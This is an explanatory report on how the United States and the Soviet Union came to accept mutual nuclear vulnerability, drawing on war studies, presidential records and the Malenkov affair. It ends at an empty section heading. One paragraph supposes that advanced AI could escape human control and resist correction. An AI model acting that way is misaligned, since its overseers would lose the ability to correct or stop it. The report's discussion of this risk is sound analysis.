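# When rival states accept that a technology endangers both of them

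## What it means for rivals to accept a shared danger

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other unacceptable harm, no matter who strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this point during the Cold War, after both had spent years trying to avoid it. According to the National Security Archive (2021), neither superpower wanted to be inferior in the middle years of the Cold War, and both sought an advantage. Yet in 1972 they signed a treaty that gave up almost all defence against each other's long-range missiles, which left both countries open to attack.

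A government's leaders may have signed such a treaty because they concluded that they could not escape the danger. Or they may have signed for temporary reasons, such as cost, and kept looking for a way out. Historians still dispute which of these happened, and part of the dispute is about what counts as accepting a danger.

### The rivalry in dates

- 1945: The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
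- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb and ends the American monopoly.
- 1952: The United States tests a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful design.
- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
- 1962: The Cuban missile crisis brings the two states close to nuclear war.
- 1963: Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and, with Britain, ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere.
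- 1969: The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) begin.
- 1972: The two states sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, together with a five-year freeze on missile launchers.
- 1983: President Ronald Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defence against missiles.
- 1985: Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declare in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
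- 1991: The two states sign START I, a treaty that cuts their long-range forces, and the Soviet Union dissolves.

### Leads, balances and first strikes

Superiority is a lead in forces or technology that a government thinks is large enough to win a war, coerce its rival or escape serious harm. The size of the lead required depends on what the rival has. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), a history of American nuclear policy, distinguishes three levels. A state with absolute superiority could destroy its rival without risking irreparable damage to its own society. Essential superiority is enough to decide any conflict short of unrestricted nuclear war. Marginal superiority is an edge in related fields such as stealth aircraft and command networks. According to Njolstad, the United States had absolute superiority until about 1955, tried to preserve essential superiority under President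 John F. Kennedy and sought marginal superiority by the late 1970s. A government can therefore abandon one level and pursue a lower one under the same name, so saying that it "gave up superiority" is ambiguous unless the level is specified.

Parity is rough equality between two rivals in the capabilities that matter, though people disagree about which capabilities those are. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, but it did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States led in both.

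A first strike, in the strict sense, is an attack that aims to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, noted in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that any nuclear state can shoot first, but that a first-strike capability normally means the power to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation. A state can counter this with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Waddell (1961), writing for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, represented the two capabilities as a boundary on a graph of both sides' forces. The attacker needs enough weapons to destroy the victim's forces and still hold a reserve. The defender can feel secure if enough of its weapons would survive to inflict intolerable damage.

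A count of weapons is therefore of little use by itself. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that a few hydrogen bombs on each side would not keep the peace automatically, as many believed. A retaliating force must survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, estimated that if ten bombers were kept at ten separate, heavily protected points, the chance of any one surviving a massive missile attack would be about one in a million.

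Counterforce means aiming weapons at the enemy's forces instead of its cities. Damage limitation means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war, by destroying enemy weapons first, by missile defence or by sheltering people. In their study of whether the United States should pursue damage limitation against China, Glaser and Fetter (2016) contrast it with deterrence, which tries to dissuade the enemy from attacking without acting against its weapons. Damage limitation by one side weakens the other side's deterrent, as McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson in a secret 1964 memorandum. Soviet missiles, for example, would deter the United States less if Americans were better protected from them.

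### A strike worked through

Suppose that one state owns 1,000 warheads and its rival attacks them first. The attack destroys 95 percent, so 50 survive. Of those, 80 percent work, which sends 40 towards the attacker, and the attacker's missile defence stops half. Twenty get through. If N is the number of warheads at the start, d the share that the first strike destroys, r the share of survivors that work and b the share that the defence stops, then:

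warheads that get through = N × (1 − d) × r × (1 − b)

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20

If the first strike instead destroys 99 percent and nothing else changes, 10 warheads survive, 8 work and 4 get through. The improvement of four percentage points cuts the retaliation by four-fifths, because only the surviving warheads can hit the attacker, and their number falls from 50 to 10.

A planner on the attacking side could call this hopeless, because four hydrogen bombs on four cities would be the worst day in the country's history. Glaser and Fetter quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who held that political leaders would see even one such bomb on one city as "a catastrophic blunder". The planner also could not trust the 99 percent figure. The State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967) reports that estimates of silo hardness,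 missile accuracy and weapon reliability, among other things, ranged widely. If the true figure were 98 percent, 8 warheads would get through instead of 4. Before any war begins, the victim could also restore the original 20 by building up to 5,000 warheads, or by hiding its missiles well enough that 5 percent survive again. *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent's memoir of a career in the Air Force and at RAND, describes a year-long official study of every programme for limiting damage, from shelters to missile defence. The study mainly concluded that offensive weapons dominated the balance.

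The encouraging reading compares this outcome with what happens if the rival fires first, when all 1,000 of its warheads are available, 800 work and 400 get through. Having only 20 get through is much better than 400, 4 is better still, and better missiles or radars could lower the number further. Glaser and Fetter explain why sane people can hold both views. In calm times a leader compares acting, and risking retaliation, with not acting at all, and almost nothing is worth losing a city. In a severe crisis the leader may believe that the enemy is about to launch anyway, and then the choice seems to be between a larger catastrophe and a smaller one. But that belief may be false, and if the rival was not going to fire, the first strike has led to four explosions where there would have been none.

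Rivals must also judge how much damage is "unacceptable." In the early 1960s McNamara defined assured destruction, the damage that American retaliation must be able to inflict, as the loss of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By American calculations, this would take about 200 one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Glaser and Fetter note that this threshold largely reflected the point at which more warheads would add little damage, and did not come from a study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. The calculations also left out damage from fire, and later estimates that include it suggest that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of the American population.

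Glaser and Fetter therefore use a range in their own analysis, from 10 medium-sized warheads on ten cities up to 40 megatons. If the warheads in the example carry a megaton each, an attacker who adopts the upper limit would count 20 arrivals as meaningful damage limitation, while one who adopts the lower limit would need to reduce arrivals to 4. Bundy called ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history", but Wohlstetter thought quite modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs to a level an aggressor could tolerate.

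Glaser and Fetter conclude that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from a Chinese attack. In a 2017 reply, Green and Long consider the ability to limit damage far more feasible in a long arms race, and worth having. The two pairs disagree about what to put into the formula and what counts as a good result, so the formula cannot settle the dispute.

### Four levels of acceptance

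Acceptance means treating a shared danger as lasting and acting on that belief, which is more than knowing that the danger exists. A government can go part of the way. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Private admission: leaders concede among themselves that the rival could do them unacceptable harm.
2. Belief that it will last: they expect no new weapon, defence or budget to change this.
3. Acknowledgement: they say so to the rival.
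4. Restraint: they limit their own forces and leave the rival able to retaliate.

Belief is the hardest of these to observe. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a doctoral study of American, Soviet and Chinese views, Milne (2017) infers it from whether officials thought their forces could limit the damage from a war to a tolerable level, whether they thought more spending could restore a lost lead, and whether they feared a coming "window of vulnerability", a period when the rival would have a dangerous edge. Someone who fears such a window believes the balance can shift quickly, and so has not accepted it as permanent. Milne concedes that officials' papers and speeches may not reveal what they thought.

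Heather Williams, in a chapter of Santoro's *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), distinguishes explicit, ambiguous and tacit acknowledgement. It is explicit when leaders use the term "mutual vulnerability" or renounce superiority, and ambiguous when they speak only of the horrors of nuclear war. Tacit acknowledgement, which this report treats as restraint, is visible in a state's forces and doctrine without any statement. Brad Roberts, in the same volume, says acceptance requires more than agreement about the technical facts. A state must also accept that its adversary feels confident of being able to retaliate, and must avoid weapons that would take that confidence away.

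Each level can occur without the next. In 2015 Milne interviewed 24 American and Chinese experts and former officials, who generally agreed that the two countries were vulnerable to each other but had no consensus that this would last. Many American strategists think it will, and in 2012 an advisory board to the State Department called it "a fact of life". Santoro reports that the US government nevertheless declined to confirm or deny it, partly because it feared that China would become bolder towards America's allies. The Cold War provides an example of acknowledgement without restraint. In the Basic Principles of 1972, a joint declaration that accompanied the arms agreements, Washington and Moscow disowned the pursuit of "unilateral advantage". But the United States kept fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, and according to Williams, the Soviet Union also continued to seek superiority.

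The levels also don't have to come in order. At Geneva in 1985 Reagan told Gorbachev that their countries were locked into mutual assured destruction, called the arrangement uncivilised and defended the missile defence programme that he hoped would end it. He acknowledged the condition without believing that it must last. Restraint can also come from a need to save money, and Njolstad counts a wish to slow the growth of defence spending among President Richard Nixon's motives for arms control. A treaty is therefore good evidence of restraint but weak evidence of belief. A frank memorandum about casualties proves private admission but may not prove any of the other levels.

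### Dangers that no rival intends

The strike calculation concerns harm that a rival chooses to inflict. Nuclear weapons can also go off through a false alarm, a technical fault or an officer who acts without orders, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter an event that nobody decides on. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, preventing war by accident or miscalculation calls for positive signals, so that forces go ahead only when an order reaches them, while deterring a deliberate attack calls for a command system that can survive one. According to an official synopsis, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara relied on the threat of destruction to deter a deliberate attack, and wanted forces to limit the damage if deterrence failed through accident or miscalculation.

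Measures against one of these dangers can worsen the other. Wohlstetter observed that scattering weapons widely or keeping more armed bombers in the air would help them survive an attack but also make accidents more likely. In Glaser and Fetter's analysis, damage limitation carries a similar risk, because a state that fears losing its missiles may launch them hastily, on unreliable information.

A state's technology can harm its own people without an enemy being involved. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout, some of it over the country that carried them out. Njolstad finds that this health hazard was a more important motive for the 1963 test ban than arms control, and that the treaty had little effect on military programmes. Fallout gave each government a reason to stop testing, whatever it thought of the other's intentions. Because fallout also crossed borders, each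 government gained more if the other stopped too.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control. One route is misuse, such as a government or terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen or disable a country's power supply. Another is accident, such as the failure of a system that helps run military warning or vital infrastructure. A third is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misuse by a rival government is closest to a missile attack, and a threat of retaliation might deter it. Loss of control is closer to fallout, because the danger can begin with a country's own system and reach its own people first, although fallout does not pursue goals or resist correction. In both cases, a lead over a rival does not protect a country from what it has itself released.

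## The case that American leaders accepted mutual vulnerability

From Hiroshima until about 1952, most American nuclear war planners expected their country to win a nuclear war. In September 1963, the general in charge of the government's secret war studies told President Kennedy that American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States struck first. Those who think American leaders accepted mutual vulnerability rely mainly on what presidents heard and said in private between those dates. The government kept most of that record secret for decades.

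### The hope of superiority

In September 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, approved a paper, NSC-30. It required the armed forces to plan for atomic war but left the decision to use the bomb to the president alone. Njolstad finds that President Harry Truman never specified what would lead him to give the order. Planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, thought an atomic "blitz" on Soviet cities would end a war, or at least stop a Soviet army on its way into western Europe.

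Truman doubted this and asked for better calculations. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the blitz would kill between 2.7 and 6.7 million people and disable 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but that the Soviet army could still advance into parts of western Europe. The Air Force did not change its mind. According to Milne, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, told fellow officers in April 1950 that his force could probably "guarantee ultimate victory" with acceptable losses. Another general calculated that a Soviet attack in 1953 would kill three to six million Americans, but thought the country would fight on.

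By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to proceed, after advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. He also commissioned the review that became NSC-68, which a group of officials under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, finished in April. The group feared 1954, when they expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs and be able to land 100 on American targets. But they thought the United States could deal with the danger by spending more. American industry had spare capacity, and they believed Soviet industry had none, so a rapid build-up could slow the loss of the American lead. Truman increased the production of bomb material in October 1950 and again in January 1952. The stockpile grew from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to more than 1,000 at the end of 1952.

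The hydrogen bomb undermined this reasoning. In March 1952, eight months before the first American test, RAND analysts estimated that a war fought with such weapons could kill 35 million Americans and 25 million Soviet citizens, which they called "national suicide for both sides". They added that a bigger American stockpile would matter less and less. Later that year the NSC conceded that the country had to accept a "substantial degree of vulnerability". This was private admission, the first of the four levels, and Truman's officials went no further. Some still hoped for a breakthrough in defence, and Milne concludes that they had not accepted vulnerability as inescapable.

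### The war studies

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a regular estimate of what a war would do to both countries. From 1955 the NSC's small and very secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee produced one. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the subcommittee's members were mainly top military and CIA officials. A staff wrote the reports under a serving general, first Gerald Thomas of the Marines, then Thomas Hickey of the Army and finally Leon Johnson of the Air Force. The generals and their staff had no professional interest in declaring nuclear war unwinnable.

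"Net" meant that the staff played out both sides' attacks and compared the results. A 1953 forerunner was narrower. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II*, it covered only what Soviet forces could do to the United States and to certain bases abroad, and did not assess whether Moscow would attack. The later studies usually began with a Soviet surprise attack about three years ahead. In the 1957 version, Soviet agents set off smuggled bombs in New York and Washington, which gave SAC enough warning to launch its alert bombers.

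In 1958 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee imagined a Soviet surprise attack in mid-1961. According to the surviving summaries, collected in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the Soviet Union explodes 553 weapons on the United States. Fires burn 169,000 square miles, lethal radiation covers half the country at its peak, and 50 million of 179 million Americans die. On Eisenhower's instructions, the American response hits military targets and cities, including every city of more than 25,000 people. It kills 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days.

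The following table combines figures from Milne and the National Security Archive.

| Report | War begins | American dead (millions) | Judgement on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1957 | 3.1 to 9.6 | The United States could hit back heavily and win |
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 to 95 | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 | "Balance of strength" favours the United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 62 to 82 | The Soviet Union suffers more, but both can fight on |
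| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 | Destruction almost beyond assessment |

The leap after 1954 reflects the hydrogen bomb. Burr (2023) writes that once such weapons became available, a nuclear war was certain to kill scores of millions of people.

The generals could forecast 50 million American dead and an American advantage in the same summary because of how the government defined success. Under official policy, the United States would "prevail" if it survived as a nation and its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. Nobody could calculate whether an enemy would lose its will. In 1955 the Weapons System Evaluation Group (WSEG), an analytical office under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that an American attack would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities. It then asked Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, through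 him, eight other specialists whether the survivors would keep fighting. They found no basis for a quantitative answer.

### Eisenhower in 1956

In March 1954 Eisenhower told the NSC that he would judge a war plan by how much it hurt the enemy, and admitted that this might seem brutal. Less than two years later he was asking what victory would be worth. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that on 12 January he asked his colleagues to imagine that they had won a thermonuclear war. He said that with American ports in ruins, the country might be unable to import raw materials for three or four years.

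On 23 January Eisenhower heard the subcommittee's latest findings and wrote about them in his diary that day (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1956). The staff had compared a war in which the United States had almost no warning with one in which it had about a month's notice that an attack was likely. Eisenhower was amazed that the extra month made no significant difference to American losses, because the Soviet Union could use the same month to prepare a heavier attack. He thought the United States could reduce its losses only by launching a surprise attack of its own during that month. He dismissed the idea as contrary to American traditions and practically impossible, since Congress would have to meet in secret to declare war.

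His remarks over the rest of the year support the same conclusion. In February he asked his military advisers how anyone could fight a war after even a small fraction of the damage in the study. In April he wrote to the publisher Richard Simon that "we are rapidly getting to the point that no war can be won", and that exact comparisons of strength were no longer the vital issue. In December, the day after the next briefing, he told the NSC that if existing forces did not deter the Soviet Union, he could not be sure that forces 20 times as strong would. Besides admitting the danger in private, Eisenhower was saying that a larger arsenal would not remove it, which comes close to believing that it would last.

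Some of his senior officials reached the same view by 1958. His national security adviser, Robert Cutler, wanted only the smallest invulnerable force that would deter a rational opponent. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that either side could achieve a "victory". Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy, proposed relying on a limited number of missile submarines, which also served the Navy's interests.

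Eisenhower did not hold this position consistently. In January 1959 he argued against any plan except "hitting the Russians as hard as we could". This can be consistent with the diary, since he expected any war with the Soviet Union to become nuclear and may have thought such a war unwinnable while still wanting a simple, terrible plan to prevent it. But he also approved the first unified American war plan, whose premise was that a big enough attack would let the United States "ultimately prevail". The 1956 documents are firm evidence of what he admitted to himself, but weaker evidence that he had stopped looking for a better outcome.

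### Kennedy and the Berlin first-strike study

Kennedy received his first Net Evaluation briefing on 20 July 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and war seemed possible. The staff described a Soviet attack in the autumn of 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans. American retaliation would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. Kennedy said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this meeting.

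The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) instead describes the meeting as one where military and intelligence chiefs presented plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive thinks this account confuses an analytical exercise with the real war plans, which other offices wrote. The Archive's reading is better supported, because the summary it obtained describes the usual Soviet surprise attack followed by American retaliation.

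Despite his horror, Kennedy still considered using nuclear weapons first. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, contains notes of his meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 27 July, one week after the briefing. Kennedy said the ability to use nuclear weapons first, "at a crucial moment", mattered most in a European war. He asked whether he could make such a decision without the enemy finding out.

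In September Kennedy received an actual proposal for striking Soviet nuclear forces if fighting over Berlin got out of hand. Carl Kaysen, an economist on his staff, had set it out in a 31-page memorandum, which General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, summarised for him on 19 September. Kaysen objected to the existing war plan, SIOP-62, because it was so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and fire back. He estimated that it would lead to at least 16 million American casualties. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the plan was also estimated to kill 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

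Kaysen's alternative depended on surprise:

1. Leave out the long-range missiles, which were unreliable, of uncertain accuracy and hard to time together.
2. Send a small number of bombers against only those targets from which the Soviet Union could attack the United States.
3. Get all of them over their first targets within 15 minutes of one another.
4. Where targets lay close together, give each bomber two of them to hit within 20 minutes, so that 21 bombers could cover 42 targets.
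5. Add spare aircraft on the assumption that a quarter would not get through.
6. Hold back the rest of the force and threaten Soviet cities with it, so that Moscow had a reason to spare American ones.

Intelligence made the scheme look more plausible. An estimate dated 21 September said the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than earlier estimates. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, feared that there were many more in areas that American cameras had not covered. Power told Kennedy on 20 September that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. Kennedy asked how much information the Soviet Union would need before it launched its missiles, and how long the launch would take.

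Kennedy never ordered the attack, and the crisis eased in October when Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Of all the episodes, this one gives the weakest support to the case that American leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. The United States may never again have been so close to being able to disarm its rival, and officials seriously examined the option. Kennedy had reasons to refuse that did not depend on believing in a lasting stalemate. The count of launchers could have been wrong, and the same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's European allies. The episode shows only that a president with a large lead would not gamble on it.

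### Cuba and what followed

Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba raised the same question a year later. The United States still had many times more weapons that could reach its rival than the Soviet Union had. The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) list McNamara, Bundy, Taylor and Nitze at the 20 October meeting where Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. In the biography *Promise and Power*, Shapley (2013) writes that McNamara, the defence secretary, privately decided during the crisis that one Soviet warhead from Cuba on one American city was unacceptable. If so, American leaders were applying a far lower threshold for unacceptable losses than the tens of millions of dead in the war studies.

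Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men spoke of a shared danger. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy on 26 October that they were both pulling on a rope with the "knot of war" tied in it, and that if they pulled hard enough neither could untie it. On 30 October he proposed a treaty to end nuclear tests. In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full.

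Ten days later the two governments agreed on the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between the capitals. In October some of their most urgent messages had taken many hours to arrive. The test ban took longer because they could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year on Soviet soil, while the Americans lowered their demand to seven. They finally banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

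Kennedy's speech is an example of acknowledgement, the third level. In it, he addressed his rival as a partner in danger. The agreements restrained the two sides very little. The hotline limited no weapons, and underground testing continued for decades. The crisis also gave Soviet officials a reason to catch up. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

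American veterans of the crisis later disagreed about how much nuclear superiority had mattered. In 1982 McNamara, Rusk, Bundy and three colleagues wrote in *Time* that it had not been a crucial factor, because American conventional forces had the advantage in the Caribbean and neither side could risk a nuclear exchange. Nitze thought it had helped make Khrushchev back down. Both views could be right, since American superiority may have frightened Khrushchev without giving Kennedy any confidence that the United States could survive a war intact.

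### The answer of September 1963

In August 1962 the Net Evaluation staff still reported that the United States would come out ahead in a war with the Soviet Union, whichever side struck first. Their scenario was a war in 1965 that began with a North Vietnamese invasion and spread to China and the Soviet Union.

For the next report, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee played out a hypothetical war beginning on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, with each side striking first in turn. This time the staff found that neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties in a full exchange in any of those years. Both studies included 1965, so the growth of Soviet forces over time cannot fully explain the new finding. The staff had also changed how they judged the outcome, giving less weight to which country would be stronger afterwards and more to whether either could bear the damage.

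General Johnson presented the results to the NSC on 12 September 1963. The Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes* (1963) includes a recording of part of the meeting, and a written summary also survives. Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable to political leaders even if the United States attacked first. Johnson said they would, because enough Soviet weapons would survive. Kennedy asked if the two countries were in a nuclear stalemate, and Johnson said they were. McNamara added that, by his department's calculations, no surprise attack could keep American deaths below 30 million. Kennedy concluded that a pre-emptive strike was no longer possible for the United States.

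This document is the strongest evidence for the case. A military officer gave the answer, the president repeated it in his own words, and the discussion covered the one option that might have offered an escape. The document reaches the second level only for the years through 1968, which was as far as the staff had looked. Johnson thought stalemate made nuclear war impossible if rational men ran both governments. Rusk replied that if each side felt sure the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them would be tempted to push too far.

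Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy two months later and held an early NSC meeting on Soviet military power. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council* shows him interrupting the briefing several times to ask for the American figures, which McNamara supplied. In September 1964 he told an audience in Seattle that the first nuclear exchange would kill 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians. He had an electoral reason to stress the danger, since he was running against Barry Goldwater, whom many voters thought reckless, but few presidents had stated the toll so bluntly.

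### McNamara's standard

McNamara at first favoured a more hopeful strategy. Under "controlled response", which he supported in 1961 and 1962, American forces would strike military targets first, spare Soviet cities and hold a reserve to bargain with. He moved away from it partly because the Air Force used it to justify ever larger forces, since there would always be more Soviet missiles to target.

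The assured destruction standard defined how much of Soviet society American retaliation had to be able to destroy. In December 1963 McNamara suggested 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities. Early in 1965 he told Congress that the figures were a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. By 1967, while the Soviet arsenal was growing, he had lowered them to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The standard served mainly as a budget rule, because McNamara could refuse to buy more forces once it was met. He held the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, to 1,000 launchers, although Air Force leaders had wanted several times as many.

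McNamara also closed the office that had supplied the most direct evidence, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. In late 1964 he proposed abolishing it, saying that other offices now did its work better, and President Johnson agreed. James Goodby, a former staff member, recalled that McNamara had been visibly angry the day before at a briefing that cast doubt on his plans for defending Europe.

Robert McNamara, the serving defence secretary, explicitly acknowledged mutual vulnerability in a public speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union could effectively destroy the United States even after a full American first strike, and that the United States could do the same to the Soviet Union. He admitted that the American lead in warheads was larger than he had planned and more than the country needed. He explained that the United States had overestimated the coming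 Soviet build-up, and that each side's precautions had driven the other's. American restraint was only partial, since in the same speech he announced a light missile defence against China, and his department was already developing missiles with several warheads.

### Why the arsenal kept growing

One objection is that presidents who thought nuclear war unwinnable kept preparing for it. The American stockpile grew from nearly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 22,000 in 1961, and peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. On this view, the buildup shows what the government believed, and the presidents' private remarks express only ordinary revulsion.

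Part of the growth had little to do with winning an all-out war. According to Milne, the United States placed short-range nuclear weapons in Europe to offset larger Soviet armies, and had about 3,000 there by 1960 and around 7,000 at the peak in 1967. Another part came from planners wanting at least a 90 percent chance of destroying each target. Unredacted cites evidence that they sought as much as 97 percent for the first 200 targets. If one weapon has a 70 percent chance of success, two independent shots raise the chance to 91 percent and three raise it to 97 percent, so the stricter standard requires 50 percent more weapons for the same targets.

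The armed services also had a different idea of victory from the presidents they served. Taylor's summary of the Kaysen study attributes the rigidity of SIOP-62 partly to a belief that winning meant "coming out relatively better than USSR", whatever the losses. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs wanted forces that could come out of a nuclear exchange with "a clear military advantage". Their strategic advisers complained that civilian drafts paid too much attention to avoiding casualties, and warned that the will to win might disappear. Congress often sided with the services, and a president who accepted stalemate in a closed meeting still had to negotiate a budget with both.

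Bundy, who had prepared Kennedy for the 1963 briefing, wrote the most influential defence of the view that private dread mattered, a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs* called "To Cap the Volcano". He argued that analysts can set "acceptable" damage at millions of lives and treat the loss of dozens of great cities as a real choice, but that political leaders find a hundred bombs on a hundred cities "unthinkable". Because each side could be certain of retaliation, he wrote, there had been no chance that a sane government in Washington or Moscow would deliberately start a nuclear war, and he expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. If Bundy is right, historians should look for the effects of belief in mutual vulnerability in decisions about war, such as those of 1961 and 1962, more than in the number of missiles.

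His argument fits those two crises, which he saw from inside the White House, but it explains peacetime policy less well. Even after the briefing of September 1963, the American war plan kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack, and later administrations added more elaborate plans for hitting Soviet forces. A government that considered its vulnerability permanent would have needed only weapons that could survive and retaliate. Robert Bowie, Eisenhower's former policy planner, had reached that conclusion in 1958 and advised the United States to discard everything beyond an adequate deterrent. McNamara's ceiling on launchers moved in that direction, but no president from Truman to Johnson took the advice in full.

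## The case that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability

Soviet leaders faced an ideological obstacle to accepting mutual vulnerability that American presidents did not. According to official ideology, capitalist states would keep causing great wars until capitalism collapsed, and socialism would win in the end. Stalin wrote in 1952 that war would remain inevitable until imperialism was destroyed. A Soviet leader who thought a nuclear war would ruin both sides therefore contradicted both the party's ideology and the generals' plans.

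For the 1950s and early 1960s, the evidence that several Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability comes from party records and notes of private conversations. For later years, historians depend mostly on what retired officers and officials said once the Cold War was ending.

### Bravo, the physicists and Malenkov

Soviet scientists carried out three nuclear tests before Stalin died in March 1953 and sixteen between that August and the end of 1955, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. Stalin's successors read both the test reports and the American press. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, a study of Nikita Khrushchev that draws on Soviet archives, describe how Soviet officials took an article about the hydrogen bomb from the American magazine *Look*, stamped it top secret and sent it to just 23 party and government leaders. The first of them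 was Georgii Malenkov, the new prime minister, who in July 1953 ordered a study of how to protect the population in a nuclear war.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and far more than its designers had expected. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) calls it the largest American test ever. Fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fortunate Dragon, and caused worldwide outrage.

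Eleven days later, Malenkov told a meeting of voters in Moscow that a new world war would destroy world civilisation, and the party newspaper, *Pravda*, printed the speech. As TIME's *THE COLD WAR* noted, Soviet citizens had heard for years that such a war would destroy the capitalist system and leave the communist world standing. Craig and Radchenko connect Malenkov's statement with his reading on the subject, which he had begun almost a year earlier, well before Bravo.

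Khrushchev, the party's first secretary and Malenkov's rival, disliked what Malenkov had said in the speech and looked into the question. On 1 April he received an unpublished article by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who headed the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues. They argued that a state with atomic weapons could hit targets thousands of kilometres from its borders and that defence against such weapons was practically impossible. They concluded that massive use would bring "the annihilation of the warring states", which had to include the Soviet Union. According to a memoir by Khrushchev's son, Khrushchev called Kurchatov for an explanation, and Kurchatov told him that the article understated the effects.

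Malenkov soon retreated to the old doctrine. In late April he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that a new war would bring down the capitalist system. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still attacked his original remark at a meeting of the party's Central Committee on 31 January 1955, calling it "politically incorrect" and "demobilizing". Molotov argued that Marx had said history was heading for the victory of communism, so a communist could not say that it might end in the ruin of everyone. The audience roared with laughter. Malenkov pleaded that he had overlooked the issue, and on 8 February he resigned as prime minister.

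In a 1955 text held by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Malenkov's accusers called his remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" and blamed him for putting light industry first. Craig and Radchenko conclude that Khrushchev used the remark against him in a struggle for power. The attack is therefore poor evidence that his accusers thought a nuclear war could be won, and Malenkov may have retracted the remark without changing his mind.

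### Khrushchev changes the doctrine

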